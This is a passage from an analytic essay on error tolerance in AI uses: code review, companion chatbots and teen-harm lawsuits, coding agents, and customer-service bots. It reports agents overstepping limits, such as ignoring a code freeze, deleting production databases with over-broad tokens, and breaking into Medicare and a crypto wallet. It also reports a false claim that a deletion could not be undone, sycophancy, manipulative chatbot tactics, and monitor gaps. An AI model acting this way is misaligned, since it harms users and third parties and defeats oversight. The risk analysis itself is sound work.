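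Monperrus argues that AI makes the problem worse because agents write code faster than people can read it. Either the review queue grows or reviewers start approving whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. Required human approval then looks like a safeguard but provides little protection. As reviewers, agents can read the whole codebase, run the tests and check every change with the same care at any hour. They can also explain changes to the rest of the team, which is one of the main benefits of human review.

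Human reviewers in the programming experiment missed most of the hidden defects while feeling confident, which supports the criticism of them. The experiment doesn't show that agents would have caught those defects. Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies partly on agents' ability to solve more than 80 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Somebody has already reported the problem in those tasks, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported ones. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail at tasks they solved on an earlier attempt.

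The most serious objection for rare errors is that the agent writing the code and the agent reviewing it may share blind spots. Suppose an agent introduces a severe bug in one change in 10,000, and a reviewing agent catches 90 percent of the bugs outside their shared blind spots. If they share no blind spots, a severe bug gets through in one change in 100,000. If half of the severe bugs fall in a shared blind spot, the reviewer misses all of those, and a severe bug gets through in about one change in 18,000. That is only slightly better than a human reviewer who misses two thirds of all severe bugs, who would let one through in 15,000 changes.

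Monperrus acknowledges the risk and proposes requiring several different models to agree before a change goes through, along with using specialised models for security. This should help, though probably less than the number of models suggests, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A person's mistakes are likely to overlap less with the models'. If a human reviewer who misses two thirds of bugs also checked the changes in the example, and those misses were unrelated to the agents', the rate would fall from one in 18,000 to one in 27,000, a modest gain for a lot of work. Human review also guards against attackers who hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the code, a threat that Monperrus says has no complete defence.

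Monperrus's proposal is less radical than its title because it would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. People would also step in when an agent reports low confidence, though a fixed rule based on what a change could damage is a better safeguard than relying on the agent's confidence.

Such a rule could also make human reviewers better at catching severe bugs. Suppose one change in 10,000 has a severe bug, and all of these bugs are in the 1 percent of changes that touch payments or customer records. People who review only that 1 percent would encounter a severe bug once in every 100 changes, which is about as rare as the targets in Wolfe's experiment. They would also have a hundred times as long for each change as people who review everything.

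## Are companion and entertainment chatbots a low-stakes use?

Some uses of AI seem harmless enough to need no human reviewer. Noam Shazeer, co-founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, argued in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023) that AI friends can launch much sooner than AI doctors. He was talking to Sarah Wang of a16z, an investment firm that had backed the company. He said the developer of an AI doctor has to be very careful not to give people false information, whereas an AI friend is "just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature."

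Character.AI lets people chat with characters, most of them created by other users. A false statement from a character usually does little harm. If a character playing a fantasy queen gets the date of a battle wrong, nobody acts on it, and Shazeer asked what standard people hold a comic book to. In the formula p = H / (nL), the severity L of such an error is close to zero, so the use can tolerate almost any number of them. The company also warned users that "everything characters say is made up" (Axios, *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun*). If AI friends help lonely people, delaying their release also does harm, and Shazeer believed that billions of people are lonely.

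The argument covers only one kind of error, though. Wang put average use at two hours a day, which Shazeer did not dispute, and said that users had sent more than 20 billion messages. If the characters sent about as many replies, a failure that happens once in a billion replies would have happened about 20 times. Shazeer wanted people to be able to talk to the characters about anything, and wanted the characters to remember far more than the last half hour of conversation. In another interview, he described users who had made a video game character their therapist, which the company had not expected. Fortune (2023) reported that most users were young.

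### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) summarises Megan Garcia's allegations. Setzer became addicted to the app within a couple of months and felt that he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia also alleged that the characters had sexualised conversations with him. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told the US Senate that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychotherapist and never told him to talk to a person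 when he confided suicidal thoughts.

These are allegations, which the judge had to treat as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead. If they are accurate, the harm built up over thousands of messages, many of which would have looked like ordinary role play. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires somebody to correct a system before its small effects add up. The adults around Setzer saw that he was getting worse, but for most of that time they did not know what to correct.

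In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. Character.AI had argued that its characters' messages were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, as they do with video games. The judge agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech.

The judge also ruled that the app counted as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Testing the accuracy of the characters' statements would not detect any of these faults.

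Finally, the judge found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. According to her complaint, Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot the founders built there, and Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Shazeer told Wang that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun.

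*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, attacks the ruling. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that an app's design can't be separated from its content because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to treating stuttering as a design fault, since a character stutters in words, but it is less convincing for a missing report button. Goldman also argued that the Constitution forbids compulsory age checks online, but the following month the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

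No court has decided whether the app caused Setzer's death, because Garcia's case was settled before trial. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. One of the families' cases concerned a 17-year-old whom a chatbot had allegedly encouraged to self-harm. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The Florida case closed in October 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

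### What happened to Character.AI

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, warned that the ban might lead some young users to harm themselves when they lost their companions, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Lawyers for the families had similar worries. The company said it had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety, reduced the permitted hours gradually and given users lists of mental health resources. Dependence makes a companion chatbot's errors harder to reverse, because withdrawing the chatbot doesn't return users to the lives they had before.

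Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, probably only partly because of the lawsuits against it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and owed more than $50 million.

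Investors valued Character.ai at over a billion dollars in 2023, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company named a buyer that had bid just over $32 million for the platform and its models. Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales need approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

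State attorneys general have objected to the sale because it includes users' conversations. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company says the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18. Jones replies that models trained on children's conversations may still contain traces of those conversations, and wants the court to pause the sale until someone has examined how the company built its models. Exposing such conversations could do severe and irreversible harm even if the chatbot characters had never said anything false.

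### When a general assistant becomes a companion

People also confide in general assistants, not just in chatbots launched as companions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

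The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. The company had recently begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it suspected had made the model more likely to flatter people. It also admitted that asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become much more common within a year and had not been a main focus of its safety work.

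An average rating can hide this kind of failure. If 999 users in 1,000 enjoy a little flattery and the other is in a crisis that the flattery makes worse, the rating still goes up. The update was a common-cause failure, since it changed the model for everyone at once. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in 1,000 would have been half a million people.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to losing the older model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some objected for practical reasons, while others described the change as losing a friend.

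Lawsuits have followed here too. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. Nolan mentions two of the earlier ones, over the deaths of a 16-year-old and a 23-year-old, and notes that OpenAI denied responsibility for the 16-year-old's death.

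### How many people are exposed?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so the estimate came to

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in November 2026 would be 1.8 million people. If ChatGPT responded well to 99.9 percent of them, it would still respond badly to 1,800 every week, or more than 90,000 times a year.

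These figures count people who seem to be at risk while using ChatGPT, whether it harmed them, helped them or made no difference. Many would have been suicidal anyway and may have found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person. The estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI has to infer a person's state of mind from text, and such rare signs are hard to count accurately.

Deaths among users don't measure the harm either. The World Health Organization's figures imply roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year worldwide. At that rate, about 2,000 people in a population of 1.2 billion would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before.

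But at this scale even a small effect matters. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by one percent, about 1,000 more or fewer people would die each year. Lawsuits can draw attention to deaths that a chatbot may have caused, but not to deaths it prevented, so researchers need comparison groups to tell which effect is larger.

### What controlled studies have found

Experiments on companion use are much too small to measure deaths, so they look at loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people.

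The best evidence that companion chatbots benefit users is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In its experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The improvement seemed to come largely from feeling heard. However, the longest experiment lasted a week.

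Longer studies are less encouraging. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants largely chose how long to spend. Lonely people may have chatted more, so this result doesn't show that heavy use made people lonelier.

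For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model internally so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then randomly assigned people to the different versions. Their trials had more than 3,500 participants, some of whom used the model for a month. Over the weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to people's emotional or social health. Psychologists associate wanting something more while enjoying it less with addiction, though the study did not diagnose anyone as addicted.

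In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had new university students exchange daily messages for two weeks with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Only those who wrote to another student became less lonely than a comparison group. The result may not apply to people who have nobody to write to, and they are presumably the most likely to want an AI friend.

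Some companion apps also seem designed to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that popular apps responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as making users feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, the most effective tactics led people to send many times more messages after saying goodbye than they otherwise would have.

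Companion chatbots probably relieve loneliness for an hour or a week, but there is little evidence yet that the relief lasts longer. None of these studies shows that the chatbots seriously harm the typical user, but an average over 981 people can't rule out severe harm to a few. By the rule of three, even if nobody in a study of that size came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 330.

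### What the entertainment label left out

The worst plausible error an AI friend could make is contributing to someone's death, which makes L enormous. Shazeer assumed the worst error was a false statement, but a character can contribute to a death without stating anything false, for example by agreeing with someone's hopelessness or discouraging them from seeing their friends.

The label also assumed that users treat what they read as fiction. Some do not, especially children and people who are unwell, and some characters make it harder for them to do so. A filing by state attorneys general, quoted by Jones, says that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised during a test by two consumer groups that anything the user shared would stay private. The company uses such conversations to train its models. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reports that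 two characters eventually supported a test user in coming off antidepressants and drew up personal plans for doing so, and that one encouraged the user to ignore their doctor. These tests show how easily an AI friend can take on the role of an AI doctor, which Shazeer thought would need so much care, though they don't show how often such failures happen, because the testers were looking for them.

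Young people are a large part of the market. A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which Nolan cites, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly.

The length of the relationship matters too. Suppose someone sends 100 messages a day for ten months, about 30,000 in all, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one message in 10,000. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is

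1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

This treats the replies as independent, which is probably too optimistic, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. A developer who tests each reply separately would miss that weakening.

In Shazeer's defence, books, films and games also reach vulnerable people, and society accepts that. American courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers liable for violence or suicide that families blamed on a game, and the Florida court cites several such cases. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, can vary its words for each user and respond to one in distress, so its developer has more opportunity both to do harm and to prevent it.

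Entertainment chatbots therefore differ in how well they tolerate errors. An adult spending twenty minutes in a murder mystery with invented suspects is close to the use Shazeer had in mind, which can tolerate many mistakes. A companion that remembers a lonely teenager's secrets and is available all night has very little tolerance for rare catastrophic errors. Both can run on the same model in the same app, and a user may move from one to the other without the company noticing.

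### Laws for companion chatbots

In 2025, New York and California passed the first laws specifically for companion chatbots, addressing hazards that calling them low-stakes ignores. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot is not human. In California, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

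California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The state's new measures also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Developers must publish a child safety risk assessment every year and submit their products to independent audits.

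New York followed in October. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies may not offer minors chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations. Violations can cost up to $25,000. The law bans 12 categories of features in all and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies will have to offer several ways of checking age, including one that does not require government ID, and delete the age data afterwards.

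The ban on building dependency addresses what Shazeer's argument missed, because a company can break the ban even if its chatbot never says anything false. The ban may be difficult to enforce, since a good memory and a warm manner can make a chatbot both more useful and harder to give up.

Age checks will also make mistakes. By the attorneys general's figures, 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belong to minors. If a check classified 95 percent of each group correctly, about 105,000 minors would pass as adults, and about 945,000 adults would get the version for minors. An operator that protects everyone as if they were minors, as California allows, avoids treating any minor as an adult but restricts every adult. That would also protect vulnerable adults, whom age-based rules otherwise leave out.

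## When does an error by a coding agent become irreversible?

Most errors in software are easy to undo, unlike harm to a companion chatbot's users. A programmer who breaks a feature often learns within minutes from a failed automatic test, and can restore the earlier version with one command. An agent that gets one change in five wrong is still worth using if each good change saves an hour and each bad one wastes five minutes. This is probably a large part of why programmers adopted AI so early. It also helped that they built the tools and tried them on their own work first, and that checking whether code runs takes little compute, which makes models easier to train.

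### What each safeguard misses

Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer, so they catch the errors that somebody thought to test for. They can also do damage, because tests of a whole system often begin by emptying the database they use so that every run starts from the same state. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an agent that ran such tests on a production database, the live one customers depend on, and cleared its tables.

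Version control keeps every version of the code that a programmer has committed, or deliberately saved to it, but doesn't protect anything else. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who allowed the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost.

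In a staged release, a change goes first to a staging environment, a copy of the system that no customer uses, and then to a small share of users. If a service handles a million tasks a day and 1 percent of them get the new version for a day, the trial covers 10,000 tasks. An error that occurs on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once during the trial, but one that occurs once in a million has only a 1 percent chance.

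Backups miss whatever has changed since the last copy, and they can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the company's live database by mistake, and GitLab then discovered that none of its five backup methods had been working properly. It lost only about six hours of data because someone happened to have made a copy that day.

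Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but it can't undo an email or payment that has already been sent. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may pay a bill again because it no longer remembers paying it. Payment systems normally block duplicates by giving each request a unique label, but an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the labels may not match. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again.

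### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a service that lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Tom's Hardware reports that he had complained of unwanted changes, overwritten code and invented data, but was still fairly positive at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database.

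According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The app and its database both ran on Replit, and the agent could still write to the live data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

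The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation offered a rollback that included database changes. The data did come back, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which for that reason doesn't call the episode a catastrophic software failure. That seems fair, but a false report like the agent's can make a reversible error permanent, because a user who believes it might start again from nothing or close the account and lose the saved copies.

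Replit's fixes included separating development databases from live ones and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can destroy only test data.

### Lost data in 2026

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, kept its staging and production environments separate, but this did not prevent a coding agent from deleting its production data on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging when its login details didn't match. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, with much broader permissions than the job required. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent used the token to send a command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's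 data. According to founder Jer Crane's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which appears on a FreeBSD forum under the name lifeof_jer, the command took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups stored with it.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he noted that Railway's system accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. This was a common-cause failure, so more backups on that volume would not have helped.

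Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost for good. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the deletion wiped out months of data and caused a 30-hour outage. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that full reconstruction would take weeks. Crane's post had 4.5 million views, and a company whose complaint attracted less attention might have waited longer, so it would be unwise to count on this kind of rescue.

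DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, had a similar loss in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code, which created duplicate resources by mistake and then deleted the whole production database while trying to remove the duplicates. Amazon, the hosting company, restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a faster support plan (TechRepublic, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

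Other losses happened on people's own computers. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that this most often happened when users gave the agent full access and turned off the sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). During the routine task of clearing up temporary files, the model would try to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, pointing it to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly delete the real home folder.

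### Harm to other people's systems

The owner of a database can choose how carefully to protect it, but an agent with internet access can also harm organisations that never agreed to use it. OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by mid-October it had listed 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two of these cases. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In the other, a model being tested found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish its task. In both cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, but the model went ahead.

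The best-documented case is from Australia. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

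The direct harm appears to have been small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent had accessed public and non-public files but investigators did not believe it had reached personal information. OpenAI likewise found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything, though the agent had created a small test file on the server. An agent that can write to a government server can presumably do more harm than reading spending statistics would. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach, which is a very long delay k in Christiano's terms.

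Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) listed three other government systems as potentially compromised. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review of the incident. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs.

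A backup would not have helped here. OpenAI can delete its copy of a file, but the file's owner has to trust OpenAI's assurance that no other copy exists.

### Security flaws that surface later

Some errors do no harm for months and are hard to undo by the time anyone finds them. Suppose an agent writes a search box for a shop's website. The code passes its tests, which use ordinary product names. Months later, an attacker types in a database command, and the site returns every customer's address.

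Working code from AI often has security flaws. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the software security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and 45 percent of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Newer and larger models were better at writing working code but not at writing secure code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 percent of the requests but code that was also secure for only 10.5 percent, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure. The researchers had picked requests on which human programmers once wrote vulnerable code, so the insecure share in everyday work is presumably much lower. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced.

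People leave such flaws too. Heartbleed, a mistake in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was exposing passwords and keys for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. But AI changes the volume. If a team makes 50 changes a day, one change in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and each flaw takes 250 working days to find, the software contains on average

50 × 0.001 × 250 = 12.5

undiscovered flaws. If agents let the team make 250 changes a day with the same care, the number rises to 62.5. To get back to 12.5, the team has to make each change five times safer or find flaws five times sooner. AI can help with the second, since models are also getting better at finding flaws, although attackers can use them as well.

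Once somebody finds a flaw, the team can usually repair the code within days, but the repair doesn't retrieve data that an attacker has already copied.

### A prototype, a live database and a medical pump

Suppose a model makes the worst plausible error in 1 of every 10,000 coding tasks, and a company will accept an average of $1 of harm from such errors per task. The tolerable error rate is then $1 divided by the severity L. The costs in this table are invented, but their proportions are realistic enough to show how much three coding tasks can differ.

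| Task | Worst plausible error | Severity | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a prototype | A day's work lost | $500 | 1 in 500 |
| Altering a live customer database, with separate hourly backups | A day's outage and an hour of lost orders | $50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Altering the same database, with backups the agent can delete | All customer data lost | $5 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Writing software for a medical pump | Ten patients killed before a recall | $100 million | 1 in 100 million |

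The model is easily safe enough for the prototype. On the live database, it fails at five times the acceptable rate if it can't access the backups and 500 times the acceptable rate if it can. Those two rows differ only in the model's permissions.

The pump is different because an agent that can edit only one folder of code could still produce software that later kills people. The US Food and Drug Administration gives the example of "key bounce", in which a pump registers a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who enters 10 may get 100. The manufacturer can replace the software, but the error is irreversible once a patient has received an overdose.

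Until the software is inside pumps at a hospital, though, every error in it is as reversible as one in the prototype, and the manufacturer can spend months testing it. An agent might therefore do useful work on a pump if the checks between its code and the patient lower the rate of fatal flaws by a factor of 10,000, which would be hard for any set of checks to achieve. Letting the same agent send updates straight to pumps in use removes that testing period.

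### What protection costs in speed

Separate backups slow an agent down least, because it can work at full speed while the system makes them. They require storage and some staff time, and restoring from one loses any data created since it was made. After his loss, Grigorev left the agent as it was but put backups in more places, began testing every day that he could restore them, and switched on a setting that blocks deletion. A hosting company can get a similar effect by keeping deleted data for a week before erasing it.

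Limiting permissions is less convenient, because someone has to decide in advance what access each task needs, and the agent has to stop when it needs more. If the PocketOS agent's token had worked only in staging, the agent would have had to leave its login problem for a person to solve. Users are tempted to grant full access because it avoids these interruptions. Tenten, a software consultancy, recommends giving agents read-only access by default, with separate permissions for writing and deleting, and login details that soon expire.

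Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agent actions are irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and needs confirmation only for the irreversible ones, it would make about eight requests. At two minutes each, these would take 16 minutes of a person's attention. The delay is a bigger problem, because if the person takes 15 minutes to notice each request, the agent is idle for two hours, and an agent that works overnight may stop until morning. Asking about all 1,000 actions would take 33 hours of attention per day, and people would soon approve them without reading them.

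The protection a confirmation step provides depends on what enforces it. On OpenAI's tests of whether a model asks before acting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for a general category, where 1 is perfect. Those scores are good for a model but poor for a safeguard that must block every unapproved action. A database that blocks all deletions until a person approves them doesn't rely on the agent to ask, whereas Lemkin's code freeze did.

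An automatic reviewer is faster than a person. In an internal OpenAI test reported by Tenten, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in unintended ways 22.0 percent of the time without such a reviewer and 4.3 percent with one. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. The reviewer removed about four fifths of the older model's failures but only a quarter of the newer one's, perhaps because the failures that remain in a better model are the ones another model would classify as reasonable. OpenAI also offers a monitor that can stop an agent, but it reviews actions without holding them up, so a nine-second deletion could be over before it reacts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

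Most of these measures protect against an agent that changes or deletes something. Read-only access may be the cautious choice for a database with good backups, but an agent that can read customers' records and reach the internet can leak them, and the Medicare agent did nearly all of its damage by reading data.

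## Is customer service a low-stakes use?

A chatbot that only answers customers' questions can't delete a database. Most questions are about late parcels, opening hours or refunds, and if an answer is wrong, the company can usually apologise and return the money. Two well-known failures, at Air Canada and Cursor, fit this description fairly well.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights that should have cost 979, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

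In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is part of the company's website. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the page the chatbot linked to. The adjudicator answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The error was reversible, although it took Moffatt 15 months to get the ruling.

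The coding tool Cursor had a similar failure in April 2025, when it began logging customers out as they switched between devices. Customers who wrote to the company got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, the policy did not exist, and the real cause was a bug. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread among programmers within days, some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised. The false answer did very little harm to each customer who believed it, but it probably harmed the company more, because people stopped trusting its answers.

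### One false rule, many customers

Both chatbots got a rule wrong, and a chatbot that has a rule wrong may repeat it to everyone who asks. That makes it a common-cause failure, with a total loss of

loss per conversation × affected conversations per day × days until someone corrects it.

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day and gives a false refund rule in 50 of them. Each of those customers relies on it, and the airline honours the promise at a cost of $650, about what Moffatt won. The airline loses $32,500 a day. Air Canada admitted that its chatbot's words were misleading 89 days after Moffatt read them. Over 89 days, the loss would be

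650 × 50 × 89 = $2,892,500.

If all its other answers were right, the chatbot would have been 99.5 percent accurate throughout.

Fifty unrelated errors a day would cost just as much while they lasted but would be harder to stop, because each might need its own correction. A false rule is also easy to find by testing. If every customer who asks about refunds gets the same wrong answer, a tester needs to ask only once, whereas catching a random failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations takes thousands of trials. An airline that tested the chatbot every morning on the fifty policy questions where wrong answers cost the most could limit the loss in the example to about one day's worth, or $32,500.

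Customers sometimes do this testing for the company. Cursor's users quickly discovered the false policy because many of them had the same problem and discussed it online. Bereaved travellers are much less likely to do this, so errors on rare or private matters may last longer.

### What a refund cap does

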